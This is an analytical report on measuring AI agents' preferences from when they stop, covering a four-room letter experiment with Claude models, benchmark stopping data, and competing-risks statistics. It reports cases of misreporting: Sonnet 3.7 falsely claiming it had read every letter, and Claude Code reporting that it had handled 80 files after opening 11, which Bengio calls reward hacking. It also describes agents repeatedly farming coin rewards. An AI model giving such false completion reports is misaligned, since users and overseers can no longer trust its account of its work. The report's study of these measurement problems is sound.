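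Each session began with a tour in which the agent saw the first 25 words of every letter and described each room in a sentence or two. The harness repeated these descriptions at every later decision. After the tour, the agent could enter a room, read a letter, step into the hallway, or "wait and reason". It automatically answered every letter it read, and the harness prompted it to write a diary entry every 30 seconds. Sessions lasted 20 minutes for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and 10 minutes for Sonnet 3.7.

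Each model had ten sessions of free exploration and twenty with coins. In the cost condition, the harness gave the agent 200 coins and notified it after the fourth letter that entering a room now cost 20 coins for the preferred topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 2 for criticism. In the reward condition, entering a room instead earned 2 coins for the preferred topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 20 for criticism.

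| Model and condition | Sessions starting in the preferred room | Letters read | Letters in preferred room | Letters in criticism room | Share in preferred room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free | 9 of 10 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 42% |
| Opus 4, cost | 8 of 10 | 16.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 36% |
| Opus 4, reward | 6 of 10 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 33% |
| Sonnet 4, free | 10 of 10 | 17.4 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 55% |
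| Sonnet 4, cost | 8 of 10 | 13.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 28% |
| Sonnet 4, reward | 8 of 10 | 10.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7, free | 4 of 10 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26% |
| Sonnet 3.7, cost | 6 of 10 | 12.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 27% |
| Sonnet 3.7, reward | 6 of 10 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 19% |

Letter counts and shares are per-session averages. The criticism-room figure of 4.4 for Opus 4's cost condition is calculated from the individual sessions, because the printed average of 4.0 doesn't match them. An agent that picked rooms at random would start in the preferred room in a quarter of sessions and read about a quarter of its letters there.

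### Why a first choice demands less

The agent makes its first choice right after the tour, with its own descriptions of the rooms in front of it, and needs to make only one valid request. To produce a letter count that reflects its preferences, it also has to remember what it has read, notice what is left, understand the coins and keep going for many minutes. Suppose it has a 5% chance at every step of falling into a loop it can't leave. It would then have a 95% chance of getting through one step but only a 36% chance of getting through 20.

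The harness announced the coin rules only after the fourth letter, so all three conditions were identical when the agent chose its first room, and we can pool those choices. Sonnet 4 started in the preferred room in 26 of 30 sessions, Opus 4 in 23 and Sonnet 3.7 in 16. Sonnet 4 did so in 8 of its 10 sessions in the cost condition, but this doesn't show that its preference held despite the costs, because it hadn't yet been told about them.

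Sonnet 3.7 probably did favour its preferred topics, although Tagliabue and Dung concluded from its free sessions that it had "apparently no favored theme", and the letter counts are consistent with their conclusion. The pooled figure is 16 starts in the preferred room out of 30. Random choice would give 7.5 on average, and the probability of it giving 16 or more is about 1 in 1,200. Sonnet 3.7 probably favoured its preferred topics less consistently than the two newer models did, so some of the difference between the models may be a real difference in preference.

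The interviews before the experiment also allow for that possibility. When asked what it would most like to discuss "if given complete freedom", Sonnet 3.7 named its top theme, creativity, in 44 of 100 answers, while Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 named theirs in 79 and 84. With a slightly different question, though, all three models named their favourite about equally often.

An agent's first choice provides only one observation per session and doesn't measure how strong a preference is. An agent might also save the best room for last. Wang and colleagues found that several models in their forced-choice experiments strongly favoured an option because of its position. In the four-room experiment, the preferred topics could be in any room, so such a habit would pull the share of first choices that went to them towards 25%, which could hide a preference but would be unlikely to create the appearance of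 one.

A disagreement between two measures also doesn't prove that an agent was confused. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes using five kinds of prompt. In the five models with complete data, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the kind of prompt. The models answered single questions and had no rooms to navigate, so measures can disagree even when an agent has nothing to operate. Hung planned a behavioural task with costs and rewards but never ran it. To show that confusion affected the results of the four-room experiment, we need evidence from its sessions.

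### Sonnet 3.7 thought it had finished

The clearest evidence comes from Sonnet 3.7, which nearly always stopped exploring early and claimed that it had read everything. It usually entered this waiting loop after reading about ten of the 80 letters. In all ten free sessions it read at least two letters in every room, and in four of them it read exactly two in each. It seems to have followed a routine of sampling every room and then reporting that the job was done. An agent that follows such a routine will read about a quarter of its letters in each room, whatever it prefers.

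The researchers tried to correct the mistake with two changes to the prompt. When the prompt included "You have read X out of 20 letters", Sonnet 3.7 finished every letter in a room before moving on. When it included "Total letters in the environment: 80", the model explored more but treated the number as an instruction to read all 80. They dropped both versions and went back to the prompt they used for the other models. They also halved the session, because after 400 seconds the agent only repeated that it was waiting.

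These discarded trials are the best evidence that Sonnet 3.7 had stopped by mistake, because it kept reading once it knew how many letters there were. The evidence is imperfect because the new text also seems to have given the agent a target, and an agent can read to reach a target without preferring to read. The new text would also have made the letter counts useless as a measure of preference between rooms. An agent that reads all 80 letters reads 20 in each room, so only the order in which it reads them could show which room it prefers.

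The researchers reasonably kept the original prompt, because changing it for one model would have made the three harder to compare. But the data still reflected the false belief, and halving the session removed only the idle minutes at the end. A longer session probably wouldn't have helped either. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) tested three open-weight models that often alternated between the same two actions, and found that they still performed poorly with a larger budget of 30 steps.

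In the free sessions, Sonnet 3.7 waited because it thought there was nothing left to read. The reward condition rules out the possibility that it had trouble using the controls or preferred to sit still. In that condition, after it decided that no letters were left, it went in and out of the criticism room to collect coins, ending with an average of 1,150. No room gave more than 20 coins per entry, so this took at least 57 entries in ten minutes.

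The agent earned coins for entering a room, whether or not it read anything there. An agent that believes it has read every letter gives up nothing by collecting coins, so its behaviour after that point can't show how it would trade letters against coins, even though its preference for coins looks strong in this condition.

### Sonnet 4 after the coins arrived

Sonnet 4 clearly preferred one room in its free sessions. It started there every time and read more than half of its letters there, including all 20 in one session. In the cost condition, the share it read in that room fell to 28%. The model often decided after 300 to 600 seconds that it had read everything, and then looped. In one session it noticed a loop and broke out of it. In others it either recognized that continuing was futile but carried on, or never noticed the loop.

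Loops alone can't explain the fall, because they should reduce reading everywhere. Sonnet 4 read more letters outside the preferred room than before, an average of 9.9 compared with 7.6, so the costs must have redirected some of its reading. But Sonnet 4 misunderstood the costs, so this shift wasn't necessarily an ordinary response to them. It didn't realize that paying 20 coins once gave it access to every unread letter in a room. Its 200 coins would have paid for ten visits, and it ended with 130 on average.

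In some sessions, Sonnet 4 repeatedly paid to enter the preferred room and left without reading. It was choosing that room at the highest price available, but these visits did not register as interest because the measure counted letters read. This looks much more like weak execution than weak preference. It is impossible to say how much of the overall fall came from confusion, because the agent, which had not been told what the coins were for, may also have tended to avoid high prices.

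Tagliabue and Dung interpret the remaining 28% as evidence of a strong preference, because the preferred room cost ten times as much as the criticism room. That argument would be stronger if the agent had paid for each letter. Instead, it paid to enter the room, so the price per letter depended partly on how well it understood the rule. In the preferred room, an agent that reads ten letters on one visit pays two coins per letter, while one that reads a single letter pays 20.

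The harness may have caused the false belief that every letter had been read. It stated the number of letters only at the beginning and kept only the last 100 actions in the agent's memory, so the number eventually dropped out. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such cuts on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The model repeated a tool call and got back the same result in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history, and in 65.3% when the harness cut off the older part. In a more direct test, removing only the record of the latest call increased how often the model repeated that call from 3.3% to 48.8% of samples.

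Missing information was only part of the problem, because the harness still listed reading a letter as an available action. Similarly, in about a quarter of Chen and colleagues' runs with a summarized history, the model repeated a call that was still in its context word for word.

The same code ran all three models, yet Opus 4 avoided these loops. Tagliabue and Dung think the likely reason is a difference in capacity. *TIDE* (2026) supports this, finding that larger models loop less than smaller ones in the same family. But Sonnet 4 is also faster than Opus 4. In a session limited by minutes, a faster agent takes more actions and loses the early information sooner, so Opus 4 may have kept that information longer only because it took fewer actions. Whether a model escapes a loop also depends on the task. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), where models find routes between Wikipedia pages,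 Gemini 3 Pro recovered from 62% of its loops on easy tasks but only 10% on the hardest.

### Opus 4's coins and pauses

More capable models can also make mistakes that affect these measurements. Opus 4 misjudged its spending and sometimes acted as if it had no coins left, although the harness had given it the balance. In the eight cost sessions with a recorded final balance, it never spent more than 72 of its 200 coins. In one session, it spent only two coins, the price of a single visit to the criticism room.

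In the cost condition, the number of letters Opus 4 read in its preferred room rose from 4.6 to 6.0, but their share of all the letters it read fell from 42% to 36% because its total rose proportionally more. The lower share therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4 had become less willing to read its preferred letters. An entry fee gives an agent a reason to read more on each visit, which may explain part of the increase.

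One of these sessions ended after 700 seconds because the harness repeatedly failed to parse Opus 4's requests. The agent had read eight letters by then, two of them in the preferred room. This was a blocked stop, but the session still counts towards the average as one with little reading and no clear preference.

In a log that recorded only actions, Opus 4's long pauses would look like Sonnet 3.7's waiting loop, but the two models wrote very different things. Opus 4 wrote that it needed "to pause and integrate these experiences", described reflection as an "oasis" after difficult letters, and then went back to exploring. Sonnet 3.7 gave a false reason, rarely resumed, and didn't acknowledge its mistake when it found another unread letter. Sonnet 4 fell somewhere between them. It wrote long reflections on "a curious state of completion", but often while wrongly believing it had read everything.

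The pauses are therefore more likely than the waiting loop to have been chosen, even if we don't take the agent's explanations at face value. The harness encouraged some of this writing by inviting a diary entry every 30 seconds and calling the idle action "wait and reason". But all three models had the same instructions, so this can't explain the difference between them.

In one free session, Opus 4 also announced halfway through that the exploration was over, and the researchers ended the run. It had read exactly two letters in each room, as Sonnet 3.7 did in four sessions. It may have been satisfied with a sample or may have thought that nothing was left, and the letter count fits both explanations.

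### Could confusion create a preference?

A measure gives a false negative when it misses something real. Tagliabue and Dung note that negative results in their experiments could have many causes besides a lack of welfare, such as a model's inability to introspect, so they count such results against the measure and not directly against the idea that a model has welfare. Sonnet 3.7's letter counts look like a false negative about its preferences. Its false belief and its habit of sampling every room would hide a preference, and its first choices suggest that it had one.

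Confusion can also produce false positives, making a preference appear where there is none or look stronger than it is. Tagliabue and Dung describe Sonnet 4 announcing a move to another room and then continuing to read where it was. If that happens in the preferred room, the extra letters it reads look like further evidence of interest. Shuffling the rooms doesn't remove this error, because Sonnet 4 usually went to the preferred topics first and so was more likely to get stuck there. The letter count would still show which topics it preferred, but would exaggerate how strongly it preferred them.

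Stopping early can also exaggerate a preference. In one free session, Sonnet 4 read six letters in the preferred room, four in the coding room and none in the other two. That put 60% of its letters in the preferred room, which was above its average. It may have avoided the repetitive tasks and the criticism, or stopped before it got to them.

A researcher who counted visits instead of letters could get the direction of the result wrong. In one reward session, Sonnet 4 collected 1,162 coins, mostly by repeatedly triggering the reward for the criticism room, and wrote that it was "compulsively returning" to that room. It read four letters there and three in the preferred room.

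## Do capable models stop early too, and does a long session show interest?

Most of the early exits described so far came from models that had trouble with their environment, but strong models with working tools also leave much of their time unused. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs of seven frontier models on AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research-engineering tasks such as making a program faster. Each task has a time budget, usually two hours. The agent can submit as often as it likes, and only its best submission counts, so working longer can't lower its score.

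In 66% of the runs, the agent stopped before its time was up, at a median of 32% of the budget. The models differed widely.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median share of budget used | Rank by gain per budget | Rank by gain per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 4 | 3 |
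| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 7 | 2 |

On a two-hour task, 21% of the budget is about 25 minutes. Inability clearly doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped early, since they gained more points per hour worked than any other model. Part of that lead could come from stopping before progress slowed, but when the researchers compared all seven models over the same early part of the budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third.

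Gemini 3.1 Pro also tied for the highest capability score in Wang and colleagues' study, where more capable models tended to have longer free-time sessions. Those sessions lasted at most ten turns, so they couldn't show whether a model would leave after 25 minutes.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,517 public runs on FrontierSWE, a software-engineering benchmark with a 20-hour limit. Of these runs, 77% ended before the limit. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, but nearly all the early ones ended shortly after the agent had submitted something.

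### Did the agents stop at the right time?

An agent that stops after 25 minutes may have nothing left to gain. To check, the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget. Suppose a model attempts a task three times. After 30% of the budget, one run has 60 points and stops, another has 62 and is still going, and the third has 80. The run with 62 points is a good match for the one that stopped because their scores are close. Its later gains suggest how many more points the stopped run could have earned.

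By the deadline, the matched runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The comparison rules out the explanation that early stops simply happen on harder tasks or in weaker models. However, the runs that continued may still have had a promising idea when the ones that stopped had none. Matching AutoLab runs on recent progress as well gave gains of 4.7 to 8.4 points, but scores don't measure what an agent still had left to try.

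The most direct test would be to make an agent continue after it stops, which neither benchmark did. A third benchmark, EdgeBench, doesn't let agents stop. Of the gains its models made between hours two and twelve, 31% to 43% came after hour six, and this share was largest for GPT models. Those were different versions from GPT-5.5 and worked on different tasks, but their results suggest that GPT-5.5 could also have benefited from more time.

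Handing in work was the best predictor of a stop. Agents tended to stop right after a submission, even one that hadn't improved their score. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop was a new best 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. Once the researchers accounted for the time since the last submission, neither the current score nor recent progress predicted whether an agent would stop.

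### Misjudgement, habit or preference?

In 86.7% of the AutoLab runs that the agent ended, it claimed in its last message that the work was complete. Only 3.4% of these messages mentioned time, and agents checked the clock in only about a tenth of all runs. In about 11% of the stops, the agent announced a next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as plain text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. These blocked and mistaken stops weren't decisions to stop, and they occur in frontier models too, though they make up a small share here.

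Some of the other stops were misjudgements. In about a quarter of its final messages, the agent claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns, but in 24% of those cases another run of the same model scored higher. The same happened in 46% of cases where the agent made some other claim of completion. A higher score doesn't necessarily make those claims false, though, because a task that rewards ever higher scores has no obvious end, and the agent may only mean that it has delivered something that works.

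The timing of the stops fits a habit better. A coding assistant normally hands over its work and waits for the user to reply, and a model trained for that role could easily learn to stop at that point. In AutoLab, nobody replies, so stopping ends the run. Agents often labelled a submission as final cleanup, and they stopped soon after 31% of these submissions but fewer than 5% of the others. Zheng and colleagues didn't study how the models were trained, so this explanation of the habit is a guess.

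A habit can also be a preference if it persists when the agent's tools work and its beliefs are correct. To find out, an experimenter would have to tell GPT-5.5, just as it was about to stop, that it had an hour and a half left and that other runs of the same model had scored higher. If it stopped anyway, it would be choosing to stop. That would show a preference for ending after delivering work, but it would tell us little about whether the model likes engineering, because the agents had only one task at a time and couldn't swap it for another.

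### The complaints about laziness

Users sometimes describe early stopping and skipped work as laziness. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, notes that such complaints about ChatGPT go back to 2023 and reports a recent example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through 80 files, flag problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that it had done all 80, but it had opened only 11.

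This closely resembles Sonnet 3.7's false claim in the four-room experiment that it had read every letter. We can't tell from the anecdote whether Claude Code had lost track of the files or had knowingly skipped them. Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist, told Nolan that this sort of laziness is a form of reward hacking, in which a model takes the easiest route despite the rules it has been given. If he is right, the false report was a cover-up rather than a mistake by an agent that had lost track.

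The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chip company AMD. In April 2026, Laurenzo published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy", quitting reasoning early, avoiding responsibility and choosing the easiest or fastest action over the best one. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

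Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes that the company had made to the product:

- On March 4, it lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen.
- On March 26, it released an update that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things.
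- On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final reply. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic had undone or fixed all three by April 20. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. If this account is right, the harness and its settings caused much of what users saw as laziness in the model. An auditor who took the sessions as evidence of what Claude likes to do would have been partly measuring a default that Anthropic had chosen to save time.

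This account comes from Anthropic, which has a product to defend and doesn't say how much each change contributed. The word limit is the one cause Nolan mentions specifically, but it lasted only four days and can't explain complaints from March. Anthropic also says its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. A standard test of ability can therefore miss a fault in the harness that many users notice.

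Training may also contribute. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders favoured long answers, which taught models to keep going. Long answers cost more, so developers then pushed models to be concise, and a model pushed too far does less than the user asked. This is an expert's opinion, not an experimental result, but it describes one way models could learn to stop early without anyone intending it.

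### Wrapping up for lack of room

A capable model can stop early because it misjudges how much context it has left. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the end of its context, even if it had plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. A reminder at the start of the prompt didn't prevent this behavior, so Cognition added another at the end.

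Cognition then found a better solution. It switched on a version of the model with a million-token context but capped its use at 200,000. The model "thinks it has plenty of runway", as Cognition put it, and it worked normally. Since the model couldn't use the extra room, the early wrap-ups seem to have depended on its estimate of its limits. Most mistaken stops are harder to identify, because nobody changes that estimate to see whether the agent carries on. Cognition was fixing a product, though, and published no figures for how often the model wrapped up early before and after the change.

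Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour in their own harness. They found that summarizing the earlier conversation to free up space wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the harness had to start a fresh agent with an empty context and notes on the work so far. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone when they ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness, and that the restarts had become "dead weight".

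Cognition changed how much room the model appeared to have in its context window, although developers' name for this behaviour, "context anxiety", makes it sound like a feeling. A researcher who compared how long Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 worked on a long task might have thought Opus 4.5 was more interested, just because it didn't act as if it was running out of space.

### Long sessions with little in them

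The opposite error is to take a long session as a sign of interest. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava gave ten models folders of records from simulated public services, such as city budget proposals. Some of the records needed attention because a review was pending or data was missing. The agent could list, read and write files, create directories, run Python code and call "finish". In the open-ended sessions, the prompt was "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." or "You have no assigned task." A session could last 50 turns.

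In 80.3% of the 1,800 open-ended sessions, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the turn or time limit. In only 2.7% of them, the agent read at least five of the records, wrote nothing and called "finish". Agents read some of the records in 97% of the sessions, but much of their activity was repetition. Across the whole study, which also included sessions with an assigned task, agents spent 27% of their turns rereading files.

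Most of these agents spent long sessions on municipal records, but session length is not a reliable measure of interest. In two sessions with the same prompt and the same folder, the shorter one was more purposeful. Claude Sonnet 4 read every file once, wrote that its understanding was complete and finished on turn 9. Mistral Small repeated the same actions for 50 turns, and on the last turn it reread the introductory file it had opened on the first.

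The harness also gave agents no way to contact a user, so those that said they needed an instruction couldn't end the session by asking for one, as many might have wanted to. An agent with a question could only carry on or call "finish", and an agent without a task may not have seen anything to finish. Most of the models could produce files when asked to. Agents did so in 86% of the sessions with an explicit task.

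The study can't rule out that some of the agents were disposed to keep reading. Kozachek and Srivastava make no claims about preference and warn that terms such as "self-directed" invite "readings about mental states that the data cannot support".

### One model in two harnesses

Llama 3.1 8B often got confused and left early in Wang and colleagues' free-time sessions, but it had long sessions in the public-service study, where it was one of ten models. In a typical session there, it spent 36 of its 50 turns listing directories. In between, it created four empty directories and wrote the same kind of meaningless file three times.

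| | Free-time sessions | Public-service sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent has free time, can do what it likes and can signal when it is done | "Do what you want." or one of two similar prompts |
| Tools | Command line, web search, web pages, "done" | File and directory tools, restricted Python, "finish" |
| Starting material | An empty container | A folder of records with an introduction |
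| Turn cap | 10 | 50 |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Often short and confused, with an early exit | Typically 50 turns, mostly listing directories |

The higher turn cap can't explain the difference, because if Llama 3.1 8B had behaved in its free time as it did among the public records, it would have reached the ten-turn cap instead of leaving early. The differences between the harnesses offer simpler explanations than a preference for stopping. Such a preference could explain both results only if the model would rather list directories for fifty turns than spend a few minutes of free time on the web, which isn't impossible.

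The free-time prompt mentioned that the agent could signal when it was done, while the public-service prompts didn't mention stopping. The difference in tools could matter even more. Listing a directory nearly always works, so an agent with no idea what to do can keep doing it without getting an error. Shell commands and web requests fail more often, and the agent may give up after any failure. Because the studies differed in so many ways, we can't tell which difference was decisive.

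Llama 3.1 8B also seems to have had trouble ending its sessions, whatever it was doing. In one session, when asked to write a short summary of the files, it kept rewriting the summary for all 50 turns, while DeepSeek V3 completed the same task in three turns. When told to look at the files and see what needed doing, Llama called "finish" in only one of 60 sessions. Badly formatted actions were rare across the study, so the format of the call probably wasn't the main obstacle.

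The problem isn't limited to the smallest models. DeepSeek V3 was the other model that Wang and colleagues singled out for quitting early, yet the version in the public-service study, V3-0324, never called "finish" in its 60 sessions with the look-at-the-files prompt. It could end a session when it had a summary to write, so the lack of exits seems to depend on the vague instruction.

The same model's results can vary even within one harness. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated 15 of Llama's sessions with the same prompt and random seeds, the share in which the model wrote something or set itself a task rose from 53% to 100%. A single batch of sessions is therefore weak evidence of what this model tends to do.

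### Searching a source that doesn't help

Some agents keep going even after they have judged their own efforts useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents factual questions, a search tool and up to eight actions. In some sessions, the tool returned only paragraphs about unrelated subjects. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful. The original session continued without the question, so it couldn't influence what the agent did next.

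Every model whose judgements were recorded rated the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and stopped to answer only one of them. When the harness made it answer, it got 114 right, so it had often known enough to stop.

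Useless results could cause agents to stop, but only after a delay. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared sessions at the same step, some where the agent had judged every result useless and others where the latest result was useless but an earlier one had helped. An agent that acted on its accumulated judgements should answer more often when nothing had helped. The four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, answered 2 to 11 percentage points less often in the sessions where nothing had helped.

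An agent that has found something useful has a good reason to answer, which could explain the negative numbers. A further analysis separated this effect from the effect of a run of useless results. For the three smaller models, each additional useless result still made an answer one or two points less likely.

The basic prompt didn't include the eight-action limit or the rule that unanswered questions counted as wrong, so it could have been reasonable to keep searching. When the researchers added this information, the three smaller models answered more often, but mostly on the last possible action. When the limit doubled, their answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The length of these sessions therefore depended mainly on the limit the researchers set.

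Models also failed to act on their own estimates of what would work. At 595 points, Llama 3.1 8B estimated that it was more likely to succeed by answering immediately than by continuing, but it answered at only 32 of them. More capable models do somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one whose unprompted stopping partly followed the evidence, though it still often searched until it ran out of actions.

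These agents had an assigned question, so they may have persisted because they were interested in the answer. Their persistence is hardly evidence that they liked the search, which they had called useless at nearly every step. Free-time sessions are ambiguous in the same way whenever an agent sets itself a goal and then gets stuck.

Zhang and colleagues changed the harness so that agents stopped in response to the evidence. Once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed every action except "finish". Success with the failing tool rose for every model. In a log that recorded only the exit reason, these agents would appear to have chosen to stop, because they called "finish".

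## Can behaviour alone separate unwillingness from inability?

Even if a log recorded the true reason for every exit, it would need careful reading, because a failure prevents the evaluator from seeing what the agent would have chosen to do later. A simple model shows what an evaluator can and can't learn from such a log.

On any turn, an agent may end a session by choosing to stop or by failing, which includes both blocked and mistaken stops. Suppose two agents each have a 5% chance per turn of choosing to stop, but the reliable agent has a 1% chance of failing and the clumsy agent has a 30% chance. If h is the total chance that a running session ends on the next turn, a session gets through ten turns with probability (1 − h)¹⁰. With a cap of ten turns, the average session length is (1 − (1 − h)¹⁰) / h, which is 7.7 turns for the reliable agent (h = 0.06) and 2.8 for the clumsy one (h =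 0.35). Counting exits on the tenth turn, 46% of the reliable agent's sessions and 99% of the clumsy agent's end early.

| In 1,000 sessions | Reliable agent | Clumsy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions ending in a chosen stop | 384 | 141 |
| Sessions ending in failure | 77 | 846 |
| Sessions reaching the cap | 539 | 13 |
| Total turns | 7,690 | 2,819 |
| Chosen stops divided by total turns | 5.0% | 5.0% |

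Dividing chosen stops by total turns gives the right answer for both agents, because an agent can choose to stop only while its session is running. A session that fails on turn 3 therefore adds three turns to the total and no chosen stop. Average session length and the share of sessions that end in a chosen stop are both misleading, in opposite directions. The clumsy agent's shorter average makes it seem much less willing to continue than the reliable agent. But it seems more willing if we count the sessions that end in a chosen stop, which are only 14% of its total, compared with 38% for the reliable agent.

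The calculation depends on correct labels. If the log records one failure in ten as a chosen stop, perhaps because the agent called "done" after its tools had broken, the estimate rises to 5.1% for the reliable agent and 8% for the clumsy one. The same share of failures is mislabelled for both agents, but the clumsy agent has far more failures.

Telling the two apart by behaviour also takes many sessions. Wang and colleagues ran 20 free-time sessions per model. In 20 sessions, the clumsy agent would take about 56 turns and choose to stop about three times, which is compatible with anything from roughly a 1% to a 15% chance of choosing to stop on each turn.

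### Turn caps and changing rates

Statisticians call a session that reaches the cap censored, because we know only that it would have lasted at least that long. Without a cap, the reliable agent would average 16.7 turns and the clumsy one 2.9, so the cap hides most of the difference between them. Leaving out the censored sessions hides even more of it, because the reliable agent's average then drops to 5.0. Dividing the number of stops by the number of turns handles censored sessions correctly, since each one adds ten turns and no stops. But this rate covers only the first ten turns, so an agent that always stopped on turn 12 would have a measured rate of zero.

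The rate may also change during a session. Suppose both agents have a 2% chance of choosing to stop on each of the first five turns and an 8% chance on each of the next five. Dividing stops by turns now gives 4.6% for the reliable agent and 2.7% for the clumsy one, because the clumsy agent rarely reaches the later turns. The evaluator has to compare the agents turn by turn.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, did this with 84,540 runs of a marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or announce that it was eating its marshmallow, which ended the run. Agents that waited to the end got two. The researchers treated those runs as censored and fitted a model with a separate term for each step:

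log(h / (1 − h)) = a term for the step + terms for the model and the experimental conditions

The models differed in when they exited as well as how often. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku exited at a nearly constant rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to stop at the very beginning, and Llama 3.1 8B's exit rate peaked both early and late.

Bogdanov and colleagues call every early exit a failure because they were studying whether agents stick to a commitment. In this report's terms, most were probably chosen stops. An agent could leave with one fixed sentence, 99.98% of runs had a valid outcome, and only 1.6% of agents' stated reasons for stopping involved confusion about the rules. Yet these exits depended heavily on the prompt. Telling an agent to play a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of stopping by 8.65.

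An agent's overall exit rate can fall from turn to turn even if the agent isn't becoming more absorbed. Suppose it leaves half of its subjects at a constant rate of 20% per turn and the other half at a constant 2%. The overall rate is 11% on the first turn and 4.5% on the tenth, because by then most of the remaining sessions are about subjects with the 2% rate.

The same ambiguity came up in a debate about how agents fail at long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that agents have a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Ord later concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that results from many different tasks can't show whether the rate falls during each task or only appears to fall because some tasks are easier than others.

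### When failures lead to decisions

So far, the chance that an agent chooses to stop has not depended on its chance of failure, but real agents sometimes give up because something has gone wrong. Suppose two agents choose to stop after 2% of turns without an error and 20% of turns with one. If the first makes errors on 10% of its turns and the second on 50%, they choose to stop after 3.8% and 11% of turns overall. The agents respond to errors in the same way and every label is correct, but the second seems almost three times as eager to stop.

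An evaluator who can see the errors can calculate the rate after error-free turns separately. That isn't possible when the failure itself ends the session, because nobody sees what the agent would have done next. The clumsy agent's 846 failed sessions are compatible with very different answers to the question of how often it would choose to stop within ten turns if an engineer fixed every fault:

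- If failures strike regardless of what the agent is about to do, it would choose to stop in 40% of sessions.
- If it fails only in ambitious sessions that it would otherwise have continued to the cap, the figure is 14%.
- If it fails only on turns when it would have stopped anyway, the figure is 99%.

All three cases produce the same log. The rate of 5% per turn is correct for the agent in its current harness, but predicting its behaviour in a repaired harness requires an assumption about how failures and choices are related.

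Statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered an animal that could die from several causes. For each cause, there is an age at which the animal would die if that were the only danger. The observer sees only the earliest of these ages and the cause of death. For an agent, these ages correspond to the turn on which it would choose to stop and the turn on which it would fail.

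Tsiatis proved that for any record of times and causes, there is a set of independent causes that would produce exactly the same record. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. In one of his examples, 61% of animals would survive to age 5 if a certain cause of death were the only one, but a correct calculation that assumes independence gives 17%. More data wouldn't help, since the proof assumes that the observer knows the probabilities exactly.

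This affects human choices too. In *Competing Risks*, Rodríguez (2001) uses the example of women who stop using an intrauterine device because they become pregnant, expel it, or have it removed for medical or personal reasons. A woman may have it removed for personal reasons because it was already causing trouble, and then her decision isn't independent of the device's chance of failing.

An observer who records more than the time and cause of each stop can get around the theorem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which other measured variables make it possible to recover the separate risks. For agents, one such variable could be how often the harness produces faults. But the result holds for particular families of statistical models, so it replaces the assumption of independence with assumptions about how the variables affect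 each risk.

### Keeping only the clean sessions

Discarding every session that contains an error and studying only the rest introduces a new bias toward shorter sessions, because longer sessions have more opportunities for errors.

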